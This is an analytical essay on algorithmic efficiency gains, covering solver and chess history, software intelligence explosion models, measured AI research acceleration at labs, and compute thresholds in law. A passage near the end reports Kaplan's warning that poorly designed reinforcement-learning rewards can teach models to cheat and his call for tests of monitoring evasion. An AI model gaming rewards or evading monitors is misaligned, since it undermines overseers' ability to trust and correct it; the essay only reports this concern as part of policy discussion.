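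Mixed-integer programming is harder because some quantities, such as the number of factories a company opens, must be whole numbers. Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real problems using identical machines. He compared each version with the next on the problems that at least one of the two could solve within 30,000 seconds, then multiplied the average speed-ups to get a total of over 29,000x. Gurobi, a newer solver that Bixby also helped create, gained another 16.2x between 2009 and 2012, which brings the product to about 470,000x. This product is a projection, because each comparison used a different set of problems.

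The largest single improvement, more than 10x, came in 1998. Mathematicians had published relevant theory for thirty years, but commercial solvers had used almost none of it until the CPLEX team added as much as it could to one version. This history doesn't fit Byrnes's view that researchers quickly get close to the best available performance. But AI companies have much more money at stake than solver companies did, so they may leave fewer published ideas unused.

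### Gains across 113 families of algorithms

These solvers may be exceptional. The US president's science advisers once used linear programming as evidence that algorithms in many areas had improved faster than hardware. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, warn against generalising from that one example. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem and give exact solutions. They counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the problem's size, n.

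About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because the first method took exponential time and a later one didn't. One such problem is arranging a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to about n log n, which was still the best exact result fifty years later.

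The gain also depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 33 million for a billion. The gains from scale-dependent innovations in machine learning also grow with scale.

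Some families of algorithms have stopped improving because they have reached a proven limit. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and comparing two items can at best halve the number of remaining possible orders. Sorting by comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most about 19 million, so a better method could reduce that number by less than 3%.

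Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. The six fields included game playing, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. Grace warns that people notice fields with unusually fast progress, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. The choice of what to measure makes a large difference to estimates of progress on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT solvers improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions held between 2007 and 2011, but surveys that chose their test problems afterwards found much faster progress.

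Million-fold gains are easier to find in careless code. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a translation program that checked every pair of French and English words against every sentence, which took about 90 trillion operations. Going through each sentence and counting only the words in it took about 10 million, a 9-million-fold saving. According to the essay, rewriting slow code in a faster language often gives 10x to 100x, so the 44-fold gain in image classifiers is normal. But the translation program spent nearly all its time on checks that could not affect the answer, and nobody has identified waste of that kind in the training of language models.

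### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a more direct comparison between old and new software. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue on 11 May 1997. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) traces the machine's approach to 1970s programs that relied on hardware speed instead of imitating human thought. Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips.

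*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes a test of how much computing power a modern chess program needs to play as well as Kasparov. The experimenter took Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could search. The program reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A home computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, on sale in 1994, could run 70 million.

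The same experimenter repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors, and estimated that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. The programs of the time didn't reach that level on home computers until about 2006. The experimenter puts the gap at about ten years of hardware progress, or 100x to 1,000x in compute. The lower figure seems more likely, because ten years gives a factor of about 100 if hardware speed doubles every 18 months.

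| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8 rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Searching one-sixteenth as many positions lowers the rating by about 100 points when starting from the top of this range, but by about 900 when starting from 68,000 positions. Better software therefore can't compensate for an extremely slow machine, and the experimenter expects the saving at Kasparov's level to stay below 1,000x.

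The gain looks larger when Stockfish is compared with Deep Blue itself. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine could evaluate 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. Stockfish reaches a rating of 2850 with roughly 83,000 positions a move, about 430,000 times fewer. This ratio doesn't measure the saving in compute, because Deep Blue evaluated positions with custom circuits, whereas Stockfish uses about 3,000 clock cycles of an ordinary processor for each one. The ratings of programs and people also come from different pools of games, so they aren't directly comparable.

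The reverse experiment, reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), gave no usable number because the old program, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish on a modern computer.

Stockfish's efficiency also depended on computing power that nobody had in the 1990s. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, each lasting about 30 seconds. Playing a thousand such games one after another takes a little over eight hours. The experimenter estimated that a good home computer in 2021 searched about 500 times as many positions a second as one from 2000, so the older computer would need almost six months to play the same games to the same depth.

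The dependence is even clearer for Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network. It can reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, with roughly twice the compute that Stockfish needs, but its developers had to train the network on modern hardware first. The chess results therefore mainly measure the compute needed to run a finished program. They support Byrnes's claim that human-level AI could run on a gaming chip better than they support any claim that training could take little compute.

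### Broken barriers that save almost nothing

In October 2026, AI systems broke several theoretical barriers that had stood for decades. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Another concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method for that takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had found only slight improvements to either method, and many assumed that nobody could lower the exponents.

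*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. It solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM method would take about 1.6% fewer steps than an n^2 method with the same constant factor. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10^376 numbers. A randomized version lowers the 3SUM exponent to 1.998, which still saves only about 4% at a billion numbers.

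Before the discovery, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Within weeks of it, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a different solution to 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. Their solution takes about five pages and uses mostly familiar techniques, yet specialists had missed it for decades. A long search without success is therefore weak evidence that no better algorithm exists.

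Another supposed barrier, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in the same month. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a form of SAT with three variables in each condition, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before one of the new algorithms beats existing methods. Even after his improvements, and in a favourable case, the problem must have about 2^420 conditions, or 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a slightly weaker hypothesis remains plausible and could still support many similar limits.

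Matrix multiplication matters more for AI because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 included a method with an exponent of 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it would take 10^9 steps instead of 10^12, a theoretical saving of 1,000x. The previous record, an exponent just below 2.372, already gave a theoretical saving of more than 300x at this size. But a reader quoted in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* had found no case where the new method is faster in practice.

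The obstacle is the constant factor that these formulas leave out. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps for 65% of the algorithm families they studied. They found that constants had usually not grown, but fast matrix multiplication was an important exception. An impractical result can still lead to a useful one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first linear programming method guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Practitioners soon abandoned it, but Karmarkar's practical method followed five years later.

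### What carries over to machine learning

The yearly rates in these fields are mostly lower than those reported for language models.

| Field | Software compared | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988 and 2004 | 3,300x | 1.7x |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991 and 2007 | 29,000x | 1.9x |
| Chess | about 2006 and 2016 | 100x to 1,000x | 1.6x to 2.0x |
| SAT competitions | 2007 and 2011 | 1.2x to 1.7x | 1.05x to 1.15x |
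| Median exact algorithm, a billion items | various | varies | 1.28x |

Byrnes's estimate of 1.33x a year is close to the median, and the 1.7x for image classifiers matches the rate for linear programming. The estimates of 3x to 20x a year for language models exceed every rate in the table. Heavy investment in AI may explain some of the difference, but this comparison and the experiments on training data both give reason to suspect that the higher estimates include gains that didn't come from better algorithms.

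The older fields also have fixed targets. A linear programming solver finishes when it has found the best plan and proved that it is the best, so a speed-up from 1988 to 2004 compares identical results. A language model has no provably best answer, and developers can raise its benchmark score with training data that resembles the test. Sherry and Thompson excluded chess ratings and weather forecasts because such tasks lack either an exact mathematical definition or a verifiable best answer. Language models would be excluded for the same reason, so chess is the closest of the cases here to machine learning.

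Machine learning also lacks a useful lower bound like the one for sorting. Researchers can't tell whether language models belong with the half of algorithm families that hardly improved or with the 14% that were transformed. A past lack of progress wouldn't rule out large gains, since linear programming seemed to have stopped improving before its largest measured gains.

In most of the transformed families, a new method changed how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. For language models, the equivalent would be a better exponent in the scaling law. If the loss above its floor falls as C^−0.15, where C is compute, halving it takes about 100 times more compute, compared with 32 times more if the exponent is 0.20. If two methods with these exponents started level, the first would need about 3 times as much compute as the second to halve that loss once, and 32 times as much to halve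 it three times. The change from LSTMs to Transformers seems to have been an improvement of this kind.

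## Can large gains be found without more computing power?

In older fields of computing, people found better algorithms, often over decades. AI systems could search for them much faster, and each efficiency gain would let a company run more of these systems on the chips it already has. If the additional systems then found the next gain sooner, progress would keep speeding up without new hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

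### How r determines whether progress speeds up

Each software improvement speeds up the search for the next one by letting the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it also slows the search by using up one of the easier ideas. The parameter r, the returns to software research, measures which effect is stronger. Davidson defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

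Suppose a company has done 100 units of research so far and its AI researchers now do 100 units a year. After one year its cumulative effort has doubled to 200 units, and the next doubling will take another 200. If r is 1, the software has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who finish in a year. If r is 2, efficiency has risen fourfold and the researchers finish in six months. If r is 0.5, efficiency has risen only 1.4-fold and the researchers need 17 months. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below.

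Davidson and Houlden give a formula for this in their longer paper for Forethought. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is below 1 if adding researchers brings diminishing returns. The table uses p = 1 and an initial doubling time of three months, which Davidson and Houlden assume is the recent pace. That is 16x a year, near the top of the published estimates.

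| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | 4 years | about 256 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 2.7 months | 1.9 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 2.1 months | 3 weeks | 10 months |

A lower value of p makes the change more gradual in both directions. If r stayed at 2 forever, efficiency would become infinite after just over ten months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this absurd result by lowering r with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ultimate limit, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

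### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collected evidence on how long efficiency takes to double, including figures of 16 months for training image classifiers, 4 to 6 months for translation systems and 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota. Some of these figures covered short periods.

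They gave most weight to language models. One estimate had efficiency doubling every 8 months but left out gains from post-training. Another had it doubling about every 4 months but was based on falling prices, so it included the effect of cheaper hardware. They settled on 6 months, or 4x a year. They measured effort by the number of researchers and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which puts r above 1.

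Davidson and Houlden later adjusted the evidence to account for compute shortages and for AI researchers becoming more intelligent over time. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the probability that r exceeds 1 at about 60%.

These numbers depend directly on the disputed rate of past progress. If research effort doubles once a year, r equals the number of times efficiency doubles in a year. A rate of 4x a year then gives an r of 2, 3x gives 1.6 and 10x gives 3.3, whereas Byrnes's 1.33x gives 0.4. But his figure covers only the core learning algorithm, and AI researchers could also improve data and post-training.

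Research effort is hard to measure too. Counting researchers leaves out the compute they use for experiments, which has also grown quickly. If this compute contributed much to progress, total effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and an estimate of r based on headcount is too high.

### Scale-dependent algorithms

Another possible bias comes from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, mixtures of experts give a gain of 1.1x at 1e20 FLOP and 4x at 1e25 FLOP. A company that adopts the method while its training runs are small, and measures the benefit after they have grown, will count the whole fourfold gain as algorithmic progress. With a fixed stock of chips, it would have gained much less.

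Davidson names Ho's essay for Epoch AI as one source of the argument that scale dependence makes a software intelligence explosion less likely. Another is Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which distinguishes algorithms that depend on large amounts of compute from those that don't.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (26 November 2026), Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the correction needed is small. In another invented example, a company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and 3e25 in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a gain of 1e26 / 3e25, or about 3x.

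To find out what would have happened with fixed compute, the company should instead train a model with its 2026 methods and only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5e25 / 1e25, or 2.5x. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10x annual gains come from the first kind of calculation.

He also thinks companies probably compare their methods every few months. If training compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3x in three months, so there is little time for scale to increase the apparent value of each new method.

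Even a small correction matters when r is close to 1. Because r depends on growth rates, the correction is the ratio of the logarithms of the two gains, ln(2.5) / ln(3.33), or about 0.76. In Davidson's example, it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which means progress would slow down instead of accelerating. His numbers are only illustrative, so the real correction could be smaller or larger.

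His answer also works better for companies' own measurements than for the historical record behind the published estimates of r. In that record, training runs grew by many orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023. Forethought reports a gain of 155x, instead of 21,400x, for runs fixed at 1e18 FLOP, which implies half the growth rate. A correction of that size could lower r from 1.2 to 0.6.

Companies could settle the question by publishing how performance rises with compute for each year's methods, including results for the newest methods at the previous year's scale. They would also need to report how fast their research labour and experiment compute had grown, because r depends on both.

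### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI systems that increase a company's research labour 900-fold. If the company still had the same number of chips, each unit of labour would have a 900th as much compute for experiments.

Economists describe such a situation with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs produces. A common choice is

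R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, L is labour and C is compute, all measured relative to today. The weight a sets the importance of labour, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of either limits the pace of research.

If compute stays at 1, ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32. No number of AI researchers could make progress more than 32 times faster on today's chips under these values, though the limit is very sensitive to ρ.

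| ρ | Speed-up from 900 times more labour | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30x | no limit |
| −0.2 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.5 | 3.7x | 4x |
| −1 | 2x | 2x |

Davidson and Houlden set ρ to 0, so their model has no such limit, and they call this an important assumption.

A limit of 32x would still allow a year's worth of software progress in about 11 days. The limit might also rise over time. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past. If an experiment needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many, so software progress would partly make up for the lack of new hardware.

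This reply is less convincing for scale-dependent innovations. Testing how a method performs at 1e25 FLOP takes 1e25 FLOP, however efficient the method is. Researchers could avoid some of these tests only if they learned to predict the results from smaller ones.

Better researchers might also waste less compute by catching mistakes before a run starts and choosing more informative experiments. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five AI researchers estimated how much the imagined workforce would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. The mean rose to 14x when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress, reported that researchers expected to work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. The forecast combined that answer with other assumptions to derive a 21-fold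 speed-up in software progress.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2x to 32x for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8x. These are guesses, because nobody they cite has worked with a research staff hundreds of times larger than today's.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. On 7 August 2026, the company introduced new security restrictions for its Astra model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that Astra-class models used 59% less compute the following week in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, and that other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for compute.

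### Training time and data

New models can take months to train, which would slow the loop even if AI researchers had plenty of ideas. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, they reached much the same overall conclusion.

Data is another possible bottleneck. A computer can check the answers to many programming and mathematics problems, so AI systems can practise on them with little human help. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four capability measures, concentrated in these two subjects. In fields where only experienced people can judge the work, a company with millions of AI researchers might still have to wait for human experts to write and mark examples. An algorithm that could learn from far fewer examples would ease this problem, but the AI researchers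 would first have to find it.

### How far the explosion could go

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI systems took over all the research at a company whose stock of chips stayed fixed. They expect a software intelligence explosion to continue for at least several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. According to them, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that it would continue for more than one.

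| Progress at the recent rate | Probability of achieving it within 1 year | Probability of achieving it within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in three years and 10-billion-fold in ten. Erdil and Barnett's limit equals about one year of progress at that rate.

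The two sides could agree about how the process would begin. If software efficiency were doubling every three months and AI then made it improve eight times faster, a tenfold gain would take about five weeks. They disagree about whether progress would continue at that pace.

Making ten years of progress in one year would require r to stay high for a long time and the limit to be more than ten orders of magnitude away. The midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limit is 11 orders of magnitude, or only 9 if 1e26 FLOP is enough to automate AI research. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

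*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing these ideas directly, since experts disagree widely about how much a million superhuman AI researchers would accelerate progress. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and AI assistance, then compare the efficiency gains they found. This would help estimate ρ, although it couldn't reproduce a 900-fold increase in labour.

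### Research speed at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about AI's effect on research so far comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and conducting about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

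The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4x. Possible reasons for the difference are that earlier scores understated how capable Anthropic's models were and that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

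METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each used to contribute half of all progress. Under that assumption, if compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress became 1.9 times faster, software progress became 2.8 times faster. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI roughly doubled the speed of software progress.

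This is good evidence that AI can speed up research, but not that it can do so without more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers have had far more compute for experiments. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, according to the extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

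Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects in informal polls, estimating that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. Speeding up individuals also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since other steps in the work may hold it back.

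The index has limitations. It measures tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7x before METR added data from newer models.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

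### Research speed at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a wider set of measurements in September 2026, but they are weaker evidence of the overall pace of progress. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices outside customers pay. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting them in January 2025.

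OpenAI acknowledges that its compute supply also grew a lot over this time, so AI agents may explain only part of the increase in experiments. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

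In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

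The head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. But AI could be doing much of the work without having changed the overall pace. The October finding is stronger evidence about speed than his remark because it is based on a measured trend.

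### Efficiency gains found by AI systems

AI systems have made some kinds of training code much faster. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

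A 52-fold gain probably requires inefficient code to start with. Better hardware utilisation could make a typical large training run only about 2.5 times faster. The test therefore shows how quickly AI systems have improved at optimising code, but not that they have made Anthropic's own training runs 52 times cheaper.

The amount of code that AI helps people write is an even less direct measure, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the increase in productivity.

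Gains are much smaller where people have already optimised the training method. For example, Prime Intellect's agents achieved a 2% gain in the NanoGPT optimiser contest. The contest allowed only a narrow set of changes, so the result is weak evidence of what agents could achieve by redesigning the whole system.

AI companies may have made larger gains internally. METR received Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and data on which staff had contributed to progress. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

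## Would much larger gains be dangerous?

Efficiency gains have benefits. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. When training costs so little, universities, small companies and individuals can build models for purposes that large developers ignore. Training can also take much less electricity. The chips in the 1e26 FLOP run described earlier would use about 49 gigawatt-hours, and a hundredfold gain would reduce that to about 0.5. But companies have mostly used such savings to train better models, so their total energy use may not fall.

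Much larger gains could also be dangerous because more people could train harmful models, governments could lose track of the most capable models, and AI could improve too suddenly for anyone to prepare. The gains required for each risk differ greatly in size, and one risk can be real without the others.

### Wider access to dangerous capabilities

Suppose a model that can help someone design a biological weapon takes 1e26 FLOP to train. After a hundredfold gain, renting the chips to train it would cost about $2 million instead of $210 million, and many more groups could afford it. The danger depends on whether a lack of compute is what stops most of these groups, whether efficient methods spread beyond the companies that find them, and whether defences improve enough to compensate. A gain of 10x to 100x would be enough to be a concern, and on most published trends it would arrive within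 about four years.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They point out that each gain also has a performance effect, because a developer that spends as much as before gets a better model. In their example, a large company reaches a new capability first. Further gains let a smaller company reach it, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large company has much more capable models. Dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first at a few large developers, which gives everyone else some warning.

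The length of that warning depends on how fast efficiency improves. An organisation with a thousandth of the leader's compute would reach each capability 6.3 years after the leader if efficiency tripled every year, and three years after if it rose tenfold every year. A sudden thousandfold gain that everyone could use would remove the delay. A breakthrough is therefore more dangerous than a steady trend with the same total gain.

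Leading developers could use the delay for defence, for example by having their models find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers. Even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone had designed with a weaker model. They want large developers to tell governments about dangerous capabilities early, and governments to prepare to restrict those that are hard to defend against.

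Compute isn't always the main barrier, however. If a company publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, other people can use the model without paying to train it. Some specialised models already need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 1e20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3, and similar tools could help with weapons design. Further efficiency gains would make little difference in these cases.

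Efficient methods may also spread slowly. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that methods have since spread mostly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers.

### Compute thresholds in law

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations, according to 自由時報. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes it as the first set of US safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

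A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. But it works only while dangerous models need more compute than the threshold. If they need only slightly more, even a small efficiency gain can bring them below it.

This may have happened already, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家, McCandlish said a rule based only on this cutoff would miss some capable models. He added that the cutoff had already put an incident outside the rules, one involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

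Anthropic had called 1e26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 1e25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes the company trains more efficiently.

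Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it rises tenfold. The financial conditions leave another gap, because a run of 1e25 FLOP costs about $21 million at the rental price used earlier, and a company could train several such models without spending anywhere near $1 billion. This spares small developers the cost of compliance, but the gap matters more as the models they can afford become more capable. Anthropic accepts that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capability, and wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

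Capability tests measure what regulators care about, but a developer can run them only after training at least part of the model. Pretraining loss has the same drawback, though developers can partly forecast it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A METR employee quoted by Zvi thinks loss is a much better guide than compute, because more efficient use of compute has contributed a lot to the recent acceleration.

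Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his argument that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks such a limit would be easy to game and would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

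Kaplan and McCandlish also want regulators to consider how much AI is speeding up research. Measuring that speedup would give earlier warning of rapid efficiency gains than counting FLOP. But a legal limit based on it would be hard to set, since even METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain.

### A sudden jump from a new kind of algorithm

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that AI could go from unimpressive to far more intelligent than people in two years or less. ("Foom" is an informal word for such a jump.) He thinks a new kind of AI will replace language models, and he expects the jump to come from it. Its learning algorithm would be more like the brain's and could work out an unfamiliar subject by itself. His evidence is that one brain design, simple enough for the genome to specify, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

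He expects training such a system to take about one gaming chip and a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Training runs have grown since then, so the gain over today's largest models would be greater.

Byrnes also thinks the algorithm would attract little attention until it was almost finished, because people would notice it only once it did something language models couldn't. He guesses that researchers would then need no more than 30 person-years of work to make it superhuman. They could give it more neurons, run it faster and let copies share what they had learned. It wouldn't need to improve itself first, although doing so could shorten the process further.

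By then, he expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. If each needs 1e14 FLOP per second, the cluster of 100,000 chips assumed earlier could run 400,000 of them. If each also needed 100 gigabytes of its own memory, the upper limit Byrnes gives for the brain, the cluster could run only 80,000. Running 100 million systems would take at least 25 million of these chips, but even one cluster could supply a very large workforce almost immediately.

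The argument therefore holds only if efficiency improves by more than 1,000x and most of that gain arrives within a couple of years. If the gain came gradually, people would put the existing chips to use along the way and could respond to each improvement.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a gradual path is more likely. He expects someone to build a version of a new algorithm that needs far more compute before anyone finds the most efficient version. The early version might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would take time. Companies could run it in the large data centres they built for language models, or combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

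He also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers took many years to develop them. Byrnes uses AlphaZero to suggest that a system that reaches human level needs little additional work to become superhuman. But Greenblatt estimates from the records of related Go programs that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

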